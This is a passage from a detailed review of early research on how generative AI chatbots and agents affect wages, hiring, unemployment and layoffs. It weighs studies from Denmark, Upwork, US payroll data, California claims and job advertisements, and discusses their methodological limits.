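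Economic theory gives reasons to expect both high and low pass-through from productivity to pay. In a fully competitive labour market, workers who become more productive through their own efforts could take the skill to another employer, so their pay should rise as much as their productivity. But an employer may not know that an employee uses a chatbot, or may see no reason to reward it. Workers may also accept the same pay because chatbots make the job easier, or may overestimate the time they save.

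### What the Danish comparison could miss

The records end in December 2024, before most office workers had used AI agents, so the result applies to chatbots in their first two years. Use has grown since then. Elbrønd (2026), in *The use of AI is increasing*, reports that the share of Danes who use generative AI professionally rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025. Some economists also expect the effects of a new technology to arrive late.

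Chatbot use was not randomly assigned, so users' pay could have diverged from other workers' after 2022 for unrelated reasons, even if their earlier pay matched. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with all other workers, since an employer's policy is less likely to depend on one person's career. They again found no effect. But encouragement raised the share of users by only about 36 percentage points, so this comparison would show only about a third of any effect on the people who took up chatbots because of the encouragement.

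The survey also reached only people who still worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so the comparison of users with non-users leaves out, for example, a marketing writer who lost a job in 2023 and now drives a bus. To cover such people, the researchers followed everyone who had worked at a surveyed workplace throughout 2021 and most of 2022, including those who later left. Hours changed no differently for people from workplaces that encouraged chatbots than for people from other workplaces.

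AI could also have changed the pay of people who don't use it. If chatbots lowered the pay of every office clerk by 3%, users and non-users alike, the study would find no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard have several reasons to think this did not happen. Non-users at encouraging workplaces fared like non-users elsewhere, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

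They also built a model in which users affect other workers only if the users' own pay or their employers' hiring changes. Since neither changed, the model implies that non-users were barely affected. This reasoning fails if employers act on what they expect AI to do rather than on what it already does.

Finally, most workers in the sample negotiate their pay once a year, so they had at most about two rounds of talks between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data. Anyone who took up chatbots during 2024 had one or none. National agreements set the pay of nearly all teachers, so their pay could hardly have responded to chatbot use. Still, individual earnings in Denmark did move. After adjusting for occupation, age and experience, changes since 2022 had a standard deviation of about 30%. If the way pay is negotiated were the main obstacle to earnings gains, software developers should have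 gained more than teachers. The study found no such difference, although its estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to settle the question.

### Freelancers and the price of a job

Pay has changed for freelancers on online platforms, who have no annual negotiations and whose clients can stop hiring them at any time. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, collected the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large marketplace for short remote projects. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release.

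By April 2023, five months after the release, the number of jobs that writers and editors got each month had fallen by 2% relative to the others, and their monthly earnings had fallen by 5.2%. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which came out earlier in 2022, had almost the same effect on designers and artists, who got 2.1% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less. The pattern is less likely to be a coincidence because it appeared twice, at different times and in different occupations.

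The 5.2% loss in earnings was only about $10 a month for the average freelancer in the data, who started one job every two to three months and earned around $200 a month on Upwork. The study covers only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, and excluding those who had already left the platform probably makes the losses look smaller. It also doesn't measure work outside Upwork, although Hui and colleagues cite evidence that few freelancers use several platforms.

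Good freelancers were no safer than others, and the best may have lost the most. *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports an extra loss of 1.7% of monthly income for every 1% of higher past earnings. At that rate, a freelancer with 10% higher past earnings would lose an extra 17%, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5.2%. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and Hui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The direction also fits the trials in which AI helped weaker writers most. If a mediocre writer can produce good copy with ChatGPT, clients have less reason to pay extra for an excellent writer.

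Later studies find losses in some kinds of work and gains in others. *AI and jobs* reports that Qiao and co-authors compared translators with web developers up to October 2023. After ChatGPT's release, translators completed fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers completed more jobs and earned more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Teutloff and co-authors, who found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs. In fields where AI complements the worker, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices.

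AI's effect on freelancers' earnings also depends on how they charge. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a job that takes five hours, and AI cuts the time to two and a half. If the price stays at $100, the translator's hourly pay doubles. If the client knows about the time saving and offers $50, hourly pay is unchanged, and the translator needs twice as many jobs to earn the same income. If the client uses a chatbot instead, the translator earns nothing from the job. An employee's monthly salary would not change in the short run in any of these cases.

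*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, suggests that clients do bargain this way. Most of the freelancers used generative AI, and most of the users expected it to shrink their market. The paper reports that when clients have the same tools as workers, the price is based on the shorter time the work takes with them. The sample is far too small to show how common such bargaining is.

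Humlum and Vestergaard give three reasons why results for Danish employees differ from those for freelancers. Proofreading and translation are unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, freelancers have less job security, and a platform records only part of a person's earnings. The first two reasons suggest that what happens to freelancers could be an early sign of what will happen to employees whose work is mostly writing, but not much of a guide to what will happen to accountants or teachers.

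### Schooling and experience in US pay

Pay gaps between workers can change even when average pay does not. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for such changes in a US household survey with about 656,000 observations from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, measuring exposure with an index that Felten and co-authors built before ChatGPT.

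The return to schooling is the percentage by which one more year of education raises pay. In exposed occupations it was about 7.5% before ChatGPT, and it then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to other occupations. At that rate, four years of university would raise pay by about 2 percentage points less than before. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that the return fell because schools teach the kind of knowledge that can be written down, which language models now supply at a low price.

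The return to an additional year of experience rose by 0.26 points for workers about three years into their careers, did not change clearly at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. Added up over a career, these changes imply that a worker with ten years' experience gained about 2.3% relative to a complete beginner in the same occupation, and one with twenty-five years gained about 2.4%. The gain peaked at about 2.8% around eighteen years and disappeared by about thirty-six, and workers with longer careers than that lost ground to beginners. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that some of what older workers know is tied to older technology and has lost value.

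The higher value of early experience is the opposite of what the customer-support trial might suggest, since a tool that lets new agents perform like experienced ones should make experience less valuable. One explanation is that judgement becomes worth more when written knowledge is easy to get. Another is that employers in exposed occupations may now hire fewer young people, so those who have jobs may be better than average. Levy Yeyati and colleagues accept that this selection could account for part of the result.

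The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall in the return to schooling, which appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release, when only about a fifth of US employees used any AI at work. The two returns did not diverge beforehand, and a placebo test that dated the change to the pandemic found no effect. An older trend is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but something else that happened to office jobs in 2023 could be.

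The result depends on how researchers handle the highest earners. Until early 2023 the survey recorded very high weekly pay as $2,884.61. In April 2023 it began recording such pay as the average for top earners, which is higher, so educated workers in exposed occupations appear to get a raise just after ChatGPT came out. Levy Yeyati and colleagues correct for this change and find a falling return to schooling. They report that Absawy found a rising return in the same survey, and they consider the treatment of top earners an important difference between the studies.

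None of this contradicts the Danish result, because wider or narrower gaps between workers can leave average pay where it was.

### Claims that pay has fallen in exposed jobs

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index of Claude use. The paper reports that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no change in employment. The fall was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, with no significant effect for top earners. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

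The phrase "a 6.7% decline in wage growth" is ambiguous. Edlich and Slok estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is consistent with workers earning 6.7% less than the roughly $72,000 they would otherwise have earned. If wage growth of 2% a year had slowed by 6.7% of that rate, the loss would be about $100 each.

A fall of 6.7% in pay levels would be very large for a technology that saves US workers about 2% of their hours, and several features of the comparison could produce it without AI:

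- It uses averages for whole occupations, so pay appears to fall if an occupation hires more junior staff, even if nobody takes a cut.
- It cannot tell whether the workers whose pay lagged used AI, or whether their employers did.
- Edlich and Slok measure exposure from recent Claude logs, and changes in an occupation after 2022 may have affected who took up AI. The choice of platform matters too, as Yin and Ogut found.
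- The largest falls are among low-paid service workers, although AI use is concentrated in well-paid office work. Pay for low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, and a return to normal would look the same.

Other comparisons by exposure give uncertain or implausible results. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered wages by about 17.5% in 2023. The estimate for 2024 is about 10% and no longer statistically significant. The paper attributes the difference to adjustment in the labour market. A temporary shock to the city's office jobs after the pandemic would fit the figures at least as well, since such a large loss in the first year is hard to reconcile with any measured gain in productivity.

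*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the starting pay of young and older recruits in exposed and other industries in the United States. Young recruits' pay in the exposed industries fell by 2.7% in relative terms, with an interval from a fall of about 6% to a rise of 0.6%. The comparison covers only people who were hired and stayed, so it could miss a loss from fewer job offers.

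The Danish records provide a check on Apollo's figure of 6.7%. If pay in the 11 exposed occupations had fallen that much relative to the rest, their share of national earnings would have dropped from about 20% to under 19%, but it stayed level. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite Finnish population data in which earnings in exposed occupations did not diverge from those in other occupations. These results may not apply to the United States, but the main US payroll study also found little change in base pay, even among the young workers whose employment has fallen.

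## Total employment, unemployment and job advertisements

Earnings have hardly changed among Danish workers who use AI, but AI could still have reduced employment. Economists look for job losses in the number of people employed, the unemployment rate, the mix of occupations, and vacancies, which can move in different directions. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers with a margin of error far larger than 6,000 jobs. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it.

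Each outcome can miss some effects of AI, as an invented town illustrates. The town has 400 builders, 300 nurses, 200 clerks and 100 programmers, and everyone who wants a job has one. AI then takes over the work of 30 clerks. The last column gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

| What happens | People employed | Unemployment rate | Change in occupational mix |
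|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 clerks become nurses and builders | 1,000 | 0% | 3.0% |
| The 30 clerks look for work and find none | 970 | 3% | 2.5% |
| The 30 clerks retire early | 970 | 0% | 2.5% |
| No AI, but a recession costs every occupation 3% of its jobs | 970 | 3% | 0% |

No single measure identifies displacement by AI. Employment and unemployment change in the same way in a recession as when clerks displaced by AI can't find work. The occupational mix distinguishes these two cases, but it barely distinguishes displaced clerks who found new jobs from those who didn't. Massenkoff and McCrory studied unemployment because it is the measure closest to harm. It counts people who want a job and haven't found one, but leaves out clerks who gave up and retired.

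Vacancies should change first, because an employer can stop advertising for clerks long before it dismisses any. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that advertisements show what employers say they want, not the work done inside firms. A fall in advertisements for one role may also come with a rise for a related one. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, adds that firms may change their hiring plans before they use any AI. The tracker put the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July 2026 and 29% in September. AI did not become less capable between those months, so much of the gap must reflect something else.

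### The Yale index of occupational change

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, follows the occupational mix with what Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) calls a dissimilarity index. The standard formula is

D = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|

In the first row of the table, clerks fall from 20% of workers to 17%, while nurses rise from 30% to 31.5% and builders from 40% to 41.5%. The changes add up to 6 percentage points. This total is halved to 3% because each person who moves counts once in the occupation they leave and once in the one they join.

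The Yale researchers compare changes in the mix of jobs since November 2022 with changes over similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Their first results, published by Brookings in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed steady, and unemployed people did not increasingly come from exposed jobs.

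EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

The index can rule out upheaval across the whole economy, but it is too coarse to detect much else. The researchers accept this limitation and compare their method to an alarm that would miss a small fire on the stove but detect the house burning down. An occupation with 1% of all workers could lose half its jobs and move the index by only about half a point. If employers replaced junior programmers with senior ones, the index would not move, so it cannot measure the fall in early-career employment. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, for example when an ageing population needs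 more nurses.

### Unemployment by exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory used the US government's household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. Unemployment has followed similar paths in both groups since the pandemic. The gap has widened very slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

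They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. If AI caused the most exposed tenth of workers to lose their jobs, unemployment in the exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, far more than the method needs to detect a change. It would also detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, with unemployment doubling from 3% to 6%. But the US labour force is about 170 million people, so one point of unemployment in a quarter of it is over 400,000 people. AI could have put 200,000 or 300,000 people in exposed jobs out of work without this comparison detecting it.

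Exposed workers earned 47% more than unexposed workers before ChatGPT, and the pandemic raised unemployment far more among unexposed workers, who more often have to work in person. If interest rates or the end of pandemic spending affect office workers and cooks differently, that difference could hide a small effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

Other comparisons disagree about the direction of the effect, which is unsurprising if it is small. Brookings describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. Goldman Sachs economists found that industries with higher AI adoption had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth, a relationship they call statistically significant. But software and publishing firms adopt AI the most, and they may have had other reasons to shrink.

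Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when AI use at work may have been widespread enough for effects to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump relative to earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

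Finding work can become harder even when the unemployment rate is steady. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 25% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or 3.8%. If those rates fall to 0.8% and 20%, unemployment is still 3.8%, but the average search takes five months instead of four. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found signs of such a slowdown. Since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others.

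### California's unemployment claims

Unemployment benefit claims record job losses soon after they happen and cover far more people than a survey. In the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sort California's claims each month by how exposed the claimant's occupation is to AI. Up to May 2026, they found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, and no statistically significant rise in their share of claims compared with before the pandemic.

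Unemployment claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure hardly changed. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in technology-related industries. AI may be the cause, since these workers adopted it early. But technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising when the increase began, so the pattern would probably look similar even if AI had played only a minor part.

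The September 2026 update shows no sign of acceleration. The three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 to 49,900 when Hyman and colleagues measured exposure by what AI could do, and from 71,800 to 65,300 when they measured it by recorded use. Claims don't capture every loss, because graduates who never found a first job usually can't claim, and neither can most freelancers.

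### Employment at firms that adopt AI

Unlike national totals, studies of firms can show what happens where AI is in use. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that some firms replace labour with AI at a cost 20 to 25 times lower. The paper cautions that total employment may not fall as a result, because demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems could grow faster than AI replaces other workers.

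*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates the productivity effect, which changes a firm's demand for all its workers, from the loss and gain of tasks, which can affect junior and senior staff differently. In an invented example, an office with 100 junior and 100 senior staff adopts AI and then has 100 juniors and 108 seniors. Productivity may have raised demand for everyone by 4%, while the change in tasks lowered demand for juniors by 4% and raised it for seniors by 4%. Or productivity may have had no effect, and only the seniors' tasks grew. Both explanations fit the headcounts, so the estimated size of each effect depends on the economic model.

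Chandar and Klein Teeselink use 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They treat a company as an adopter if it advertises jobs that involve generative AI, and compare adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies, before and after adoption. Studying foreign affiliates presumably helps because a parent company is less likely to adopt AI in response to hiring conditions at a single affiliate abroad.

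Juniors became a smaller share of staff at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because the number of seniors grew and much less because the number of juniors fell. An office's junior share can drop from 50% to 48% without any junior leaving if it hires more seniors. Total employment and productivity also show signs of modest growth, which Chandar and Klein Teeselink call suggestive. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that adopting firms shrink. It covers only companies large enough to have foreign affiliates, and job advertisements are an imperfect guide to adoption because a firm can use AI heavily without mentioning it when it hires.

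### Job advertisements and AI agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result about AI agents in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*. They could not observe which firms use agents, so they inferred each firm's exposure from its share price.

They started with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of global use. Use is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Borri and colleagues count a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling another piece of software, for example to run code or search a database. Such responses rose from 0.3% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. For each firm, they then estimated

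share return = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × market return + error

over 26 weeks at a time. The coefficient β is the firm's agentic beta, which is unrelated to the beta score for tasks. It is positive if the firm's shares tend to beat what the market's movement would predict in weeks when the use of agents grows fast. In effect, the measure records which firms investors seem to treat as winners from agents.

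The outcome is the growth in job advertisements at 1,784 listed US companies, which published 34.8 million advertisements between January 2022 and July 2026. The table shows how much more slowly advertisements grew at a firm whose agentic beta was one standard deviation higher. If the betas follow a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average has a higher beta than about five-sixths of firms. All three rows adjust for industry and for firm characteristics such as size and recent sales growth.

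| Comparison | Over six months | Over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Every month in the sample | −2.1% | −3.2% |
| After the release of Claude Code 2.0 | −4.7% | −4.3% |
| After the release, within the same occupation | −3.3% | −3.2% |

The lower two rows come from an event study. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable version of its programming agent, on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues fixed each firm's beta three days earlier, so that share prices after the release could not affect it. Before the release, firms with high and low betas did not differ significantly in advertisement growth. Afterwards, the more exposed firms lagged in every month up to June 2026. The six-month estimate is 4.7%, with an interval of about 1.6% to 7.8%.

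Nine months after the release, average job advertising had grown by about 7% in the least exposed quarter of firms and fallen by roughly 1% in the most exposed quarter. The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs, where it was 4.5%, with no significant change in senior jobs. Advertised wages did not fall.

The share-price measure has an obvious attraction, because investors react to information about a firm that no list of tasks contains. Firms with higher betas also mentioned AI agents more often in their later reports to regulators. The difference was 1.4 percentage points, where the average chance of a mention was 5.5%. But mentioning agents is not the same as using them, and there are several other reasons for caution:

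- The betas behind the event study rest on very little use. Agents accounted for only about 8% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer of 2025, and the number of agentic tokens nearly halved between May and June of that year. A swing like that may reflect a few large customers more than the spread of agents through the economy.
- Each beta comes from at most 26 weekly observations, so it is noisy, and the industry averages look odd. Consumer durables, a group that includes cars and furniture, has the highest, and it is hard to see why agents would matter most there.
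- Investors may have known in September 2025 which firms planned to hire less for other reasons. Fixing the beta before the release doesn't remove that problem.
- The comparison is between firms, all of them listed on the stock market and together responsible for 18% of US advertisements in the database. It cannot show whether total vacancies fell, or whether the firms employed fewer people.

The timing also fits better with employers holding back on hiring because of what they expected agents to do than with agents replacing workers directly. The gap in advertisements was widest in January 2026, at 7.6%, when agents accounted for under 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. By June their share had more than doubled, but the gap had narrowed to 5.4%. If agents were taking over the work, the gap should probably have grown as firms used them more. An unrelated shock to the same firms in the autumn of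 2025 is also a possible explanation.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

The figures most often reported in the news come from companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Even if all 208,000 had come from the most exposed quarter of workers and none had found another job, unemployment in that group would be about half a percentage point higher, too little for Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison to detect.

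The count can be too low because it includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. The bank also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs go to different people and end when the buildings are finished.

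The count can also be too high, because nobody checks the reason a company gives, and a company that over-hired may find it convenient to blame AI. A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI, even if AI does none of their work. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles a similar count, said in April 2026 that the money for jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

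Challenger's monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI change so sharply that they are hard to reconcile with a technology that spreads gradually. Lichtenberg gives a record 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and only 1,265 in October. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) ("AI layoffs surge 16-fold in November as a wave of restructuring reaches non-tech companies") gives 20,992 for November. Announcements by a few large companies can produce such jumps, and the cuts may be years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030 through automation, according to CFi.CN.

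Cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 were 160% higher than a year earlier. But Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period, and Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that hiring plans were 36% higher for the year. Companies may be giving a new reason for cuts that they would have made anyway. Attributing cuts to AI doesn't show how many people a company would have laid off without it, and the company itself may not know.

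### Call centres

Call-centre work is a better place to look for displacement, because customer service has high observed exposure and trials have found clear productivity gains there. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, going back to 2009.

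In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount moved with employment in other office and administrative work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or declined, while other office employment has kept growing. This comparison is stronger evidence than a company's stated reason for job cuts, but the difference could have other causes, such as older kinds of self-service software or the end of a pandemic surge in customer enquiries.

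The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes an outsourcing industry in the Philippines that employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* likewise reports rapid growth in overseas call centres. These accounts can still be consistent with Revelio's, because the Philippine figure includes information technology and other business services, and the worldwide decline began in high-income countries. Part of the loss in rich countries may therefore be work that companies moved abroad, as they have done for decades without AI.

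Revelio Labs finds that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries move into technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The unemployment rate does not capture these moves, and counts of AI layoffs include them only if the employer announced the cut and named AI as the cause.

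## Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations

Early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) held 7.4% of the jobs in one large American payroll sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If employers had cut those jobs by a tenth and changed nothing else, total employment in the sample would have fallen by only about 0.7%. National employment can therefore look steady even if it has become much harder to start a career in an exposed occupation.

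In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate from payroll data that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. The paper first circulated in August 2025.

### Payroll records of several million workers

The data come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. ADP has no job title for about 30% of these workers, so where possible the researchers used a title from another month of the same person's record. They used the beta score to sort occupations into five groups.

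Household surveys include too few young workers in exposed occupations to track their hiring. The US government's monthly survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, so its estimate of their number nationwide often changes by 20% or more from one month to the next.

Across all ages, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement in these figures. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. In June 2026, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 workers in 2022). Older workers show no comparable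 gap.

The 19% is a relative figure, and most of it reflects growth and hiring that did not happen rather than lost jobs. Some of the young people who did not get an exposed job probably took a less exposed one, which widens the gap by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9%. If both groups of occupations had shrunk by that amount, the exposed group would have 98 workers for every 100 in 2022. The actual figure is 89, about 9% lower. If every missing worker found other work within the sample, the true shortfall in exposed jobs could therefore be about half of the 19%.

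The decline is fairly broad. Early-career employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed fifth of occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed fifth. Employment fell among young software developers and customer service representatives, while employment of young home health aides grew faster than that of older ones. In the most exposed jobs, employment fell by 4.5% a year among young women and 2.5% among young men. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference between the sexes to the occupations they work in.

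### Why the headline was 13%, then 16%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in the employment of young workers in exposed occupations, and the November 2025 version reported 16%. Both figures are adjusted for shocks to particular firms. If a software company with many young programmers halves its recruitment because its sales are falling, exposed employment drops for a reason unrelated to AI. The adjustment removes this effect by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month.

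The 19% figure does not include this adjustment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the unadjusted measure because it requires no modelling choices. By that measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The sequence from 13% to 16% to 19% therefore overstates the change.

| Data up to | Headline | Adjusted for firm-level shocks? | Simple shortfall |
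|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Yes | Not given |
| June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

The change of headline also obscures a weaker result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles, and the estimates within firms were sensitive to these changes. For the most exposed fifth, the estimated fall was 11.7 log points (a unit close to a percentage) in the first version. With the newer data and the same rules for choosing firms, it is 5.3 log points and not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8. With looser rules for choosing firms, both estimates are significant, at 6.8 and 11.3. Some of the simple gap therefore probably reflects which firms young exposed workers were in. The researchers accept in their summary of the revision,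 *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

### Hiring, types of AI use and base pay

Employment at a firm can fall because more people leave or because fewer join. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both, counting a worker's first appearance on a firm's payroll as a hire and their disappearance from it as a separation. Since 2022, both rates have fallen for every age group, in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have made separations rise there. The gap in young workers' employment between these occupations came from hiring, as firms recruited fewer young people into exposed jobs while those already in them mostly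 stayed.

The link between AI and employment also depends on the type of use. Using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the researchers scored each occupation on automating use, complementary use and total use, and analyzed all three together against employment growth. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use. The gap was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. Newer Claude data showed a similar pattern.

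Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be responsible, since it is hard to see why higher interest rates would hit young people specifically in jobs where users hand whole tasks to a chatbot. The evidence is suggestive, but people may delegate tasks to Claude because those tasks are standardised, which also makes them easier to send abroad or handle with older software.

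They also tested an explanation for why beginners would suffer most. Recent graduates have more codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced staff have more tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the job. A model trained on text should therefore compete mainly with graduates. An OpenAI model scored ADP's 7,514 job titles on both kinds of knowledge. Early-career employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result remains significant after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation.

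Base pay has hardly responded. At every age, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same firm. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. If employers wanted fewer beginners, economists would normally expect beginners' pay to fall. Employers may be slow to cut pay, or AI may have raised the value of some tasks while it replaced others. ADP's measure of base pay also excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the best-paid exposed jobs.

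### Description, not cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early, descriptive indicators and say they do not estimate a causal effect of AI. They claim that young people's employment has diverged between more and less exposed occupations, that reduced hiring explains the divergence, and that the pattern is consistent with AI having begun to affect entry-level work. They do not say how much of the 19% is due to AI or predict that the trend will continue.

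Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, any of which could explain a difference in employment growth. To test several of these explanations, the researchers calculated the change in early-career employment in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026, compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other features of the occupations. The table gives the difference in growth in percentage points. The first column, which they treat as the main one, covers firms present since 2018, and the second covers a larger set present since 2021.

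| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The unadjusted figure in the first column has an interval of about −25 to −11. With all three adjustments, the interval is about −19 to +3, which includes zero.

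### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), cited in the Brookings review, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates explain the fall in hiring. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. In their data on 238 million US job advertisements, vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

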